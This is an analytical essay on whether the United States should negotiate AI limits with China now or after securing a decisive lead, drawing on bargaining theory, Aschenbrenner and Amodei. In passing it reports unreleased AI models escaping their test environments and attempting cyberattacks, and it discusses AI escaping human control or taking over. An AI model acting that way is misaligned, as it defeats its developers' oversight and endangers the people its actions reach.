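# Securing a decisive AI lead before negotiating with China, or opening talks now

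## What the choice is between

An American president whose country's best AI is some months ahead of China's has to decide when to offer China terms for controlling the technology. The president could make the offer now, while Chinese developers still have a chance of catching up and their government has something to bargain with, or wait until the American lead is so large that China must take whatever terms it can get. Offering early may give away an advantage that the United States would otherwise have kept. But if the president waits, the offer may never be made, because the lead never grows that large or because something goes badly wrong while both countries race.

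The United States and China build most of the world's strongest AI, so rules that bind only one of them would leave the other free to carry on. This became a practical problem in the autumn of 2026. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) recounts that by early October the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for slower development, after unreleased models had escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, calls this *pacing*, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most advanced AI improves so that developers have time to make each model safe and outsiders have time to confirm it. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each AI company, moves on to common standards among companies in democracies, and ends with an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian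 governments. He adds that the steps need not come strictly in that order and that some may be much harder than others. Timing matters most for the step involving China.

### Leads, chips and a confusing name

*Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It is still hypothetical, but most arguments about timing depend on what would happen if one country built it first. On 29 September 2026, however, Donald Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order takes its definition from an existing statute. That statute covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, which would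 include a spam filter. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) reports that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

The renaming makes the diplomacy easy to misread. In September 2026 the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", but the Chinese State Council's text on the same agreement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) includes both texts. The subject is AI in general, and the title doesn't commit either government to discussing superintelligence in the technical sense. Spelling helps a little to distinguish the two meanings, since people in the industry usually write "superintelligence" and the government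 writes "Super Intelligence".

A *lead* is how far one country's best AI is ahead of the other's, usually measured in months. If the best Chinese model in December can do what the best American model could do in June, the lead is six months. The size of the current American lead is in dispute. Measuring it in months can also mislead, because the difference in ability between the two countries' models depends on how fast the field is moving. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. If he is right, a six-month lead is a bigger difference in ability today than it was two years ago.

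A *decisive lead* is one so large that the other side could no longer catch up or defend itself against the leader. No fixed number of months makes a lead decisive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued for winning first in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, thinks a lead of a couple of years on superintelligence would bring complete military dominance, probably enough to destroy even a rival's nuclear forces. He also finds it plausible that a lead of months would be enough, if AI were by then improving itself fast enough to go from roughly human-level to far superhuman in that time. These are forecasts about systems that nobody has built yet, so a president who relied on them would be guessing how large a lead would be decisive.

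*Compute* is the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI, and also the amount of calculation they supply. Anthropic, in an essay on where the United States and China might stand in 2028, calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models. It attributes the democracies' large advantage in compute partly to *export controls*, the limits that the United States and its allies place on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the Senate, called access to those goods the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and stands to gain from the controls, which is a reason to discount its claims somewhat. But Chhabra has a point in calling access controllable, because American officials can decide what an American chip company may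 sell, while they can do little about the talent of Chinese researchers.

There is still disagreement over how tight the controls should be. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That same week the Commerce Department had moved to stop Chinese firms from getting round the limits by renting computing power in data centres abroad. In his September essay, Amodei calls for tighter controls, with no sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China and a crackdown on smuggling and remote access. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay within two days, and the title of Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, summarises its complaint. The controls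 help to sustain the American lead, and they are presumably among the first things that Chinese negotiators would want to discuss.

### Three things called "talks"

People who argue about whether to "talk to China about AI" often mean different things by it, and some of these would require the United States to give up much more than others.

The least demanding form of talks is an exchange of views and warnings, in which officials meet, compare worries and settle whom to call when something goes wrong. American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting of this kind in Geneva in 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. The dialogue that the two governments announced in September 2026 is another example, as is the channel they agreed to open for AI incidents.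 *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it remains unclear what kind of incident would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Even a well-run exchange leaves both countries free to build whatever they like, and the leading country keeps its lead.

Limited rules on how governments use AI are somewhat more demanding. The usual example is a promise by each government that a human, never an AI system, will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi Jinping reached a broader and vaguer understanding of this type in Shenzhen in November 2026. By Bessent's account, they agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. Neither side has explained how that will work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military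 AI*). Such a rule restricts how armed forces use AI but does not limit AI development. Bessent made the same distinction, saying that the understanding had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview, he said that American labs must keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Binding limits on development are a much bigger step. They might cap the compute used to train a model or slow progress in some other way, and they would need *verification*, a way for each side to check that the other is complying. Such limits would put the lead itself at stake, because the country in front would have to slow down and the country behind would have to accept staying behind unless the terms let it catch up. Both would also worry about *breakout*, which is one party rushing to gain a decisive advantage by breaking or leaving the agreement. This is why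 Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that if being a few months behind could mean being behind for good, the temptation to cheat and the fear that the other side will cheat first would cause an agreement to collapse.

Many people who reject binding limits now accept exchanges. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, is the clearest example. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as committed to "diplomacy and dialogue on super intelligence" but unwilling to let it "drift toward global governance". Trump takes a similar position. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that he used the Shenzhen meeting to warn that regulation could hamper innovation, two months after his own government had agreed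 to the dialogue. Kratsios, Bessent and Trump belong to one administration, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions. Still, the officials most hostile to global rules are setting up a dialogue with China, so the current disagreement is very unlikely to be about whether to meet.

The choice is partly about where the meetings lead. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wrote before the September session that nobody should expect it to produce a treaty. The think tank wanted the two delegations to share their worries about "loss of control", meaning AI systems that their developers can no longer direct or stop, and then to start discussing how to moderate the speed of development. The think tank and Kratsios can both support the same meeting, but the think tank hopes that these exchanges will lead to limits, which is more or less what Kratsios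 wants to prevent.

### Three positions on a binding deal

On binding limits, the proposals differ mainly in what the United States should have in hand when it makes the offer.

Supporters of a *lead-first strategy* want the United States to secure a decisive or very large lead before negotiating with China. *Situational Awareness* proposes making China an offer once it is clear that the United States will win. Chinese leaders would then know that they could not win, and would agree to negotiate. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, it would get safety norms and a regime to stop the technology from spreading.

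Other proposals rely on threats. *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence in which any state that bids for AI dominance would face sabotage by its rivals. Goldstein and Salib prefer economic pressure. They argue that China will never accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to use the threat of "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries. Their claim challenges Aschenbrenner's plan, in which China would sign a settlement from second place. He could answer that by then China would have no better option. Much depends on whether a government in that position would sign or would first try something desperate, and Aschenbrenner himself lists last-ditch military attempts at sabotage among the things his offer should prevent.

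Supporters of *early engagement* would use whatever openings exist to negotiate before anyone has a decisive lead. The Center for American Progress concedes that this might look like "a fool's errand" between two rivals with so little trust. But it thinks failing to test the opening would be more foolish, given how fast AI is advancing and how recently AI systems have gone out of their developers' control.

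| Position | Aim | When the offer comes | What its supporters fear most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win first, then offer | A decisive or very large American lead, then a settlement on largely American terms | Once it is clear that the United States will win | Chinese superintelligence first, perhaps after a secret breakout from a treaty |
| Deter or pressure | Restraint on both sides, with sabotage or economic harm as the penalty for refusing | Before anyone has won, with a credible threat in place | A rival that has no reason to slow down |
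| Talk now | Limits that both governments accept while neither can dictate terms | As soon as possible, building on the existing dialogue | Loss of control in a race that nobody can slow |

Some people fit more than one of these rows. Amodei wants to deny China chips and wants governments to attempt global coordination. He says coordinated pacing could allow more time for safety work without giving up the American lead. Wanting to stay ahead is compatible with all three positions, at least until a deal would require giving up some of the lead.

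The two sides' fears also overlap. Aschenbrenner is as worried as anyone about a close race, in which both countries rush through the most dangerous stage of development because neither dares to pause. He argues that with a two-year lead the United States could stop for six months to make its systems safe, but with a two-month lead it could not stop at all. Supporters of early talks also want time to make systems safe, but they expect to get it from an agreement. Much of the dispute is over whether a lead, which China may erode, is a more dependable way to get that time than an agreement, which China may break.

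Writers on the subject most often compare this choice with the one the United States faced in 1945, when it had the atomic bomb and the Soviet Union did not. The cabinet disagreed over how to approach the Soviets, with Secretary of War Henry Stimson and Secretary of State James Byrnes on opposite sides. The comparison is appealing because very few governments have held a clear lead in such an important technology and had to decide how to use that lead while it lasted.

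## How waiting changes the bargain

A country whose lead is growing can expect better terms next year than today. Its rival can expect this too, and may act before then. Political scientists worked out this logic for ordinary wars before anyone applied it to AI.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asked why wars happen when, because war is costly, there should always be some settlement that both sides would prefer. In his example, two players can either agree on how to divide $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so it is worth $30 to each player ($50 minus $20). Both are therefore better off with any split that gives each of them more than $30. If one player's chance of winning rose to 80%, fighting would be worth $60 to that player and nothing to the other, so the stronger player could hold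 out for almost the full $100. Waiting for a larger AI lead is attractive because it could strengthen a country's bargaining position in the same way.

The weaker side expects its rival to grow stronger. Today the two could agree to a permanent even split, and both would do better than by fighting. But no court enforces bargains between states, and a side that has grown stronger can demand more. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot credibly promise not to. The weaker side may then turn to *preventive action*, an attack or sabotage meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger. This can happen even if neither government is aggressive or misinformed. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept", not because it expects an invasion.

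Fearon illustrates this with 1914, when the growth of Russian military power alarmed Germany's leaders. Russia might have liked to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans, where it could endanger Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. But nothing would have held a stronger Russia to that promise. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin much more willing to risk war, but not that it produced the First World War by itself.

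If the American lead in AI is growing, the United States is in Russia's position and China is in Germany's. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead to threaten their survival. One obstacle is that a penalty large enough to restrain Washington today might be trivial once the United States is far richer and stronger. Another is that intentions change, because new people take office or great power changes the people who hold it. Sacrifices made to show goodwill don't help much, since a government that planned to dominate its rivals would make the same ones to get safely through the dangerous period. Any offer made from a position of dominance, including the one Aschenbrenner proposes, has to overcome these doubts.

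### The point at which acting early pays

Fearon's model gives an exact condition for preventive action. Suppose everything the two sides disagree about is worth 1 per period. They can divide it peacefully, or the rival can start a conflict, after which the winner permanently takes the whole 1 per period. The leader would win with probability p₁ if the conflict happened now and p₂ if it happened in any later period. The conflict does the rival damage worth c in every period from then on. (Fearon uses a single lump sum, but spreading the damage out makes the result easier to read.) The rival values a gain only δ times as much if it comes one period later, where δ is between 0 and 1.

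If the rival acts now, it wins with probability 1 − p₁ and pays c, so it expects 1 − p₁ − c in each period. Over all periods, that adds up to:

(1 − p₁ − c) / (1 − δ)

If the rival holds back, the leader's chance of winning rises to p₂. The leader will then demand as much as it can without provoking a conflict, which leaves the rival with 1 − p₂ − c per period. The most the leader can offer to keep the peace until then is the whole of the present period, worth 1. Holding back is therefore worth at most:

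1 + δ(1 − p₂ − c) / (1 − δ)

The rival stays peaceful only if holding back is worth at least as much as acting now. Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ and cancelling the common terms gives:

δp₂ − p₁ ≤ c(1 − δ)

The right-hand side is small because the later settlement leaves the rival no better off than a later conflict would, so by keeping the peace now, the rival only delays its losses from conflict by one period.

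With δ = 0.9, c = 0.2 and p₁ = 0.6, acting now gives the rival 0.2 per period, or 2 in total. The condition for peace becomes 0.9 × p₂ ≤ 0.62, so the rival does better by acting now if the leader's chance of winning is due to rise above about 0.69. If it is due to reach 0.75, holding back gives the rival at most 1.45, compared with 2 from acting now. A rise of only about nine percentage points is enough to cause preventive action, even though the model lets the leader give away everything in the first period. If the leader gave the rival only 0.4 in that period, in line with the rival's present strength, the threshold would fall to about 0.62.

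The speed of the change matters as much as its size. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that the same mechanism underlies several apparently different causes of war. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides save by not fighting. With the numbers above, a jump from 0.6 to 0.8 in a single period gives the rival a reason to act preventively. If the same rise takes three roughly equal steps, bargaining can hold at every step, because the leader can compensate the rival a little at a time. AI that speeds up its own development is therefore worrying, because it could turn a gradual shift into a sudden one.

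Raising the cost of conflict, c, from 0.2 to 0.3 barely moves the tipping point, from 0.69 to 0.70. But at 0.3 the rival can expect no more than 1 in total from a conflict, and the leader can match that by conceding a single period. At that cost or higher, preventive action is never worthwhile for the rival, however strong the leader is going to become. A nuclear war would presumably cost far more than 0.3, so in the model China has little reason to start one. Covert sabotage might cost much less, and would be more tempting if it could do lasting damage. However, c measures the cost relative to what is at stake, so a government that expected to lose its independence would accept losses that it would never accept over a trade dispute.

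The result also depends on how much the stronger side would demand. Fearon assumes that it takes all it can get, whereas Powell's condition allows for the most generous promise it could credibly make. Suppose the leader would also lose 0.2 per period from conflict. Even a leader certain to win would then be better off leaving the rival 0.2 than fighting over it. If the rival could count on that share, holding back would be worth 2.8 and the peace would survive any rise in the leader's strength. But if the lead was so decisive that the leader would lose nothing from conflict, it would have no such reason to share, and the rival would do better to act preventively once p₂ passed about 0.89. A very large lead therefore removes the leader's main incentive to share, even though it makes sharing easier.

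Meeting the condition makes preventive action profitable in the model, but does not by itself make it likely. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They add that the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that an attack would be especially likely if the other side's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

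China's doubts about American AI should also help keep the peace. Patell and Guest point out that an adversary may not be sure that AI can bring a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one aggressively. Each doubt reduces the reassurance the adversary needs. In the example, suppose China sees a 40% chance that the leader's odds will jump to 0.8 and otherwise expects them to stay at 0.6. The average is 0.68, just below the tipping point. At 50%, the average is 0.70, and acting early becomes the better choice for China. So evidence that the American strategy was working could provoke the reaction Washington wants to avoid.

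There are ways to ease the commitment problem. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by limiting its new strength or transferring some of it, as European powers did when they let rivals gain territory in compensation. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States place assets in escrow, which it would forfeit if it broke its word, but they worry that the gains from domination might outweigh any realistic deposit. Katzke and Futerman are more pessimistic, and argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that no realistic commitment can change the incentives when a state's survival is at stake.

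This seems to me to be the best theoretical reason for negotiating early.

An agreement that limited AI development itself would prevent a sudden jump in the leader's strength, so China would not have to trust an American promise about how the United States would behave after such a jump. This protection would last only as long as neither side could break out of the agreement quickly.

### Dealing now, waiting, or trying both

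The leader's own choice needs a different calculation. The numbers in this example are invented only to show how the parts fit together. Let 1 be the value to the United States of an ideal settlement, and 0 the value of no agreement.

Suppose an offer made now has a 0.3 chance of success and would produce a deal worth 0.5. Its expected value is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

Suppose the United States waits two years, with a 10% risk each year of a disaster that ends any chance of a deal, such as a war or an AI system that nobody can control. The chance of getting through both years is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it does, there is a 0.4 chance that the United States has a decisive lead, in which case an offer succeeds with probability 0.5 and the deal is worth 0.8. Otherwise, an offer succeeds with probability 0.2 and the deal is worth 0.4 because the terms are worse. The expected value of waiting is 0.81 ×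 (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.4), or about 0.168.

Waiting is worth slightly more than making a single offer now. But the United States can also make an offer now and wait if China refuses, which is worth 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.168, or about 0.268. That is much better than waiting alone if the refusal does no harm. Even if it does some harm, offering first is better unless the refusal destroys more than about 84% of the value of bargaining later.

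| Change to the invented numbers | Wait | Try now, then wait | Damage from a failed attempt that makes waiting better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.168 | 0.268 | More than 84% |
| Early offer has a 0.1 chance | 0.168 | 0.202 | More than 22% |
| Decisive lead has a 0.8 chance | 0.272 | 0.341 | More than 36% |
| Yearly risk of disaster is 2% | 0.200 | 0.290 | More than 64% |
| Yearly risk of disaster is 20% | 0.133 | 0.243 | Even total loss is not enough |
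| Decisive lead has a 0.8 chance, later offer then has a 0.9 chance and is worth 0.9, yearly risk is 2% | 0.638 | 0.596 | None needed |

When a failed attempt does no damage, trying for a deal first is better whenever a deal today is worth more than the average value of waiting. The early deal is worth 0.5, and waiting is worth 0.168 once the risks are included. Waiting is worth much less than the 0.8 deal that might follow a decisive lead, because the United States can't be sure of getting that deal.

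The last row comes closest to what supporters of the lead-first strategy believe. They expect to get the lead, expect China to accept their terms afterwards, and think the wait is fairly safe. With those numbers, an early offer is a mistake even if it has no other drawback, because China might accept it and leave the United States with a worse deal than it could have had by waiting. Their case therefore depends on all three beliefs being right.

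These inputs also affect one another. If a decisive American lead becomes more likely, preventive action becomes more tempting, so the yearly risk should rise. Doubling the chance of a decisive lead to 0.8 raises the value of waiting from 0.168 to 0.272 if the risk stays at 10%, but only to about 0.215 if the risk doubles too. The example also favors waiting by counting a disaster as no worse than a failure to agree. If a disaster counted as −1, the value of waiting would fall from 0.168 to about −0.02.

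Early talks could cost the United States its lead if Washington relaxed export controls as a gesture, or slowed its own companies while China stalled. Suppose a failed attempt removes any chance of a decisive lead, leaving only the worse terms. The value of bargaining later then falls by 62%, from 0.168 to about 0.065, but trying first is still worth about 0.195. Trying first remains better than waiting as long as the early offer has at least a 24% chance of success. With a 10% chance, it is worth only 0.108, and waiting is clearly better. Waiting would also be better if failed talks let China take a decisive lead and Washington regarded that as much worse than no agreement.

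Talks need not shrink the lead that much. The two governments can negotiate while both keep developing AI, and even if the leader paused, its lead would take time to disappear. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas spreading from the leader. As the follower closes in, it has less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. The real time could be shorter, but the model suggests that a brief pause for negotiations would give up much less than the whole lead.

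An early deal also doesn't have to give both countries equal terms. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calculates that a country with an 80% chance of winning the race might still gain by joining a treaty, depending on how much it values winning and how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. If equal terms didn't attract the leader, the country behind could offer concessions. The United States may therefore be able to use its present lead to negotiate better terms, without waiting until that lead is decisive.

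### Hidden strength, domestic politics and uncontrolled AI

Both calculations assume that the two governments agree on who is ahead and by how much. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that governments often disagree about this, and each has reasons to hide the truth. If both players in the $100 example were sure of winning, each would demand at least $80 and no split could satisfy them. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders thought Japan would not dare to attack them. Japan understood the military balance much better, but explaining how it planned to win would have made victory less likely.

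AI makes this harder because its power is hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues contrast it with planes and missiles, which can be counted, and warn that both sides could enter a war expecting to win. Companies also have unreleased models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can race or hold back, and finds that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. When the risk of disaster is moderate, restraint lasts only if each firm can see the other's new models soon enough. An American president may therefore not know the starting odds, let alone the odds in two years.

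The models also represent each country as a single decision-maker. Powell shows that when two domestic factions compete for power, the ruling faction may choose to fight if winning would help it stay in office, even though a settlement would leave the country as a whole better off. A president could likewise reject a good AI agreement because signing it would look weak. Domestic politics also makes promises less believable. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit.

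Finally, in Fearon's model one side always wins, but if an AI system escaped human control, both governments could lose everything they were bargaining over. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that for China, an American superintelligence that took over would be no better than American domination. Even if China fully believed an American promise of restraint, it would therefore still have a reason for preventive action unless it also trusted American developers to keep their systems under control.

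A shared danger can also make restraint easier. Fudenberg and Koh model competition between profit-seeking firms, though they think the model might apply to the United States and China. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only outcome that can last. At moderate risk, either racing or mutual restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other, and at high risk it no longer makes sense for both to race. Under restraint, the leader slows down and lets the follower catch up, which is what supporters of a decisive lead want to prevent. Restraint also requires both sides to take the danger seriously. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to attack a rival over it but also more likely to underestimate the risk of losing control.

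## The plan to win first and then offer a deal

Leopold Aschenbrenner published the best-known version of the lead-first strategy, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. The offer to China is the last of its six steps, and each step depends on the ones before it. He starts from the view that China can still catch up, because it can build power stations and data centres faster than the United States and can steal the ideas it doesn't invent.

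### From locked laboratories to an offer

The plan puts security first because China could steal the American lead. Aschenbrenner expected that within a few years, the American labs' better algorithms would be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But he thought someone could explain the essentials in an hour-long call, and he expected the labs to leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months. Stealing a finished model would do more damage. If Chinese spies copied an AI system that could do AI research, China could start its own cycle of self-improvement and overtake the United States by being less careful.

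The second step is to build the largest data centres in the United States rather than in what Aschenbrenner calls "dictatorships that offer easy money", where a host government could seize the machines or copy the models on them. The third is to bring in the government, as he thinks AI companies have a duty to work with the intelligence agencies and the armed forces. In his next chapter, "The Project", he predicts that the US government will have some form of national superintelligence programme by 2027 or 2028, because he doesn't trust a start-up to guard or control something so powerful.

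The fourth step is a lead of about two years. Aschenbrenner argues that this could be decisive by comparing it to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that speed, each year of lead is worth at least ten years of ordinary progress, so two or three years would match the coalition's advantage. But Iraq, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner responds by forecasting sensors that could find the quietest submarines and tiny drones that could disable missile launchers, but nobody has shown that these would work against a large nuclear arsenal.

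The United States would then use part of its lead for safety, either by delaying for perhaps six months or by moving a large share of its compute from making models more capable to making them controllable. Both options shrink the lead, and the final step depends on what remains. If China kept the same pace, a six-month delay would cut a two-year lead to 18 months, which is probably still decisive by Aschenbrenner's estimates, but it would cut a nine-month lead to three months.

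The last step is to offer China and other adversaries non-interference and shared peaceful benefits in exchange for non-proliferation and safety norms. Non-proliferation presumably means that China would not build superintelligence, or would build it only within limits set by the United States. Aschenbrenner does not specify which he means, who would inspect Chinese data centres, or whether non-interference would cover Taiwan, which Beijing treats as an internal affair and he describes as a free neighbouring nation. Beijing would value the guarantee much less if it excluded Taiwan, but an American president would find it very hard to include the island.

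### The months before the offer

China's motive for preventive action would be strongest just before the offer, and Aschenbrenner acknowledges this danger. He expects a limited window before rivals can no longer catch the leader, and a big incentive for them to disable the leader's data centres before it can build missile defences or drone swarms. He calls the early incentives for a first strike "tremendous".

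In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) raises the same problem with Amodei's wish for a large American lead. Americans may see that lead as a margin of safety, but Beijing could see it as a sign that its time to act is running out. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Chinese leaders might respond by moving against Taiwan, attacking American interests or disrupting the American AI effort.

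Aschenbrenner answers that the offer is partly meant to prevent this, because a government that expects tolerable terms has less reason to risk attacking a nuclear power. But Chinese leaders would have to hear the terms, and believe them, while an attack was still possible. Washington could publish the terms years ahead with little downside, which would improve on Aschenbrenner's plan.

Publishing the terms would solve only part of the problem. Chinese leaders will not settle for second place until they realise they have lost, but the plan is safest if they realise it too late to act. They may also disagree that they have lost. Bauschard points out that AI-driven drones need factories, minerals, energy and trained engineers as well as good software, and a country can be behind in one of these and ahead in another. Aschenbrenner expects automation to give the country leading in AI an overwhelming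 industrial advantage too, but he thinks its economy could take up to a decade to pull far ahead. Until then, Chinese leaders could look at their own factories and reasonably conclude that they could still win.

### Why he rules out an earlier treaty

Aschenbrenner accepts these dangers because he expects cheating to destroy any treaty signed during a close race. He thinks governments will take the risks of superintelligence seriously only when they also see that whoever builds it first will dominate the others, so they will be tempted to break a treaty as soon as they are willing to sign one. He adds that climate treaties have a poor record, even though he considers climate change a far easier problem.

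Aschenbrenner thinks limits on AI would resemble the abolition of nuclear weapons more than the arms control agreements of the 1980s. Those agreements reduced nuclear arsenals substantially but left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each. If one of them had secretly built more, the other could still have destroyed it, so cheating offered little advantage. Abolition would be much less stable, because the first country to build a few weapons in secret could threaten everyone else. Limits on AI would have the same weakness, he argues, because if a lead of a few months is decisive, a short secret programme could give one country that lead.

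Aschenbrenner cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a case in which disarmament during rapid change made the situation more dangerous. The treaty limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, and navies did respond by competing in cruisers, whose numbers it left unlimited. But it is weak evidence for sudden breakout, because battleships took years to build and the treaty stayed in force until the end of 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it would leave. Japanese naval leaders resented the treaty because it allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five that Britain or the United States could have. Aschenbrenner's own deal could fail for a similar reason, since it would also require a proud rival to accept an inferior position indefinitely.

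Whether an AI agreement would behave like the 1980s treaties or like abolition depends on how far a cheater could get before the other side noticed and caught up. Aschenbrenner's claim is about the early phase around superintelligence, when he expects progress to be fastest. An agreement that stopped both countries well short of that phase would leave a cheater with further to go and give the other side longer to respond. His argument is therefore strong against a last-minute treaty but weaker against one signed years earlier. He could reply that no government will accept serious limits so early. The new US–China dialogue doesn't refute that, because neither government has agreed to limit development.

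Aschenbrenner does trust one precedent, nuclear non-proliferation. In his account, the United States had the lead, offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology, and in return got a non-proliferation regime backed by American military power. He calls this "the only path that's been shown to work".

The precedent fits smaller countries better than it fits a main rival. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, the Soviet Union had had the bomb for almost 19 years and China for nearly four. The treaty recognised both as nuclear-weapon states, and Soviet diplomats helped write it. This is good evidence that two rivals who both have a dangerous technology can agree to keep it from others, but not that a leader can persuade its strongest competitor to go without. China's position in AI is much closer to the Soviet Union's than to that of Sweden or West Germany,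 which gave up the option of building a bomb. Aschenbrenner could answer that Soviet spies helped end the American monopoly, and that this is why his plan begins with security.

### A promise from the winner

Aschenbrenner's settlement would be stable in one way that an early treaty might not be, because a United States that was two years ahead could survive some Chinese cheating. China would have no such protection against American cheating, since the United States would already have the advantage that a country would hope to gain by breaking out of a treaty. This is the commitment problem again, and Aschenbrenner makes the American promise harder to believe by explaining, in the same chapter, how superintelligence could destroy a rival's nuclear forces and by insisting that the free world must prevail over authoritarian powers.

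The terms also conflict with each other. To enforce non-proliferation, American officials would need to know what was happening inside Chinese data centres and have some way to punish violations. "Non-interference" could then mean only something narrower, such as leaving the Communist Party in power at home. A share of the peaceful benefits would make China richer without enabling it to defend itself.

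The best reply is that China would only have to prefer the offer to the consequences of refusing, even if it didn't fully trust the promise, and a country that had already lost would have few alternatives. The promise might also be easy to keep, because a United States made enormously rich by superintelligence could give China a generous share of its wealth and hardly miss it. This explains why a defeated China might sign, but it does much less to reassure China while it is still deciding whether to accept defeat. Washington could offer something it could not take back, such as technology that would help China's nuclear deterrent survive, but it would then give up some of the dominance it had raced to achieve.

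### A lead with no finish line

Four months after Aschenbrenner's essays, Amodei proposed a related strategy, which he called an "entente", in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if temporary, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support. Eventually the remaining adversaries would be so isolated that they would do better to take the same bargain and stop competing with the democracies.

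Aschenbrenner also wants an alliance of democracies to lead, but he would wait until victory is clear before making adversaries an offer. Amodei's coalition would start making offers much earlier, to other countries first. China would then face a growing bloc instead of a single moment of defeat, which might make the shift in power more gradual. However, Amodei wanted countries that took the bargain to support the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. The Chinese Communist Party could easily see this condition as a threat to its rule, and the condition is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's guarantee of non-interference.

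When the Chinese company DeepSeek released models nearly as capable as the best American ones in early 2025, Amodei concluded that the plan needed stricter enforcement. In an essay quoted in his interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, he called export controls "even more existentially important" than they had been a week earlier.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, because Washington has tightened chip controls and stopped Chinese labs from training their own models on the answers of stronger American ones ("distillation"). In the bad one, Washington has done neither and China is only a few months behind. Anthropic supports safety discussions with Chinese experts now, where possible, but thinks engagement is most likely to be productive when the United States has a large advantage.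 In 1945, James Byrnes similarly hoped that the atomic bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with.

Anthropic's reasons are more convincing about American behaviour than about Chinese behaviour. It argues that in a neck-and-neck race, companies feel pressure to release models without proper safety measures, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A large lead would relieve that pressure in the United States, but Chinese companies would still be trying to catch up, from further behind. In the good future Anthropic describes, the United States can use its advantage as leverage to get Beijing to cooperate on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. That is a forecast, and Anthropic doesn't say what Washington would offer or demand.

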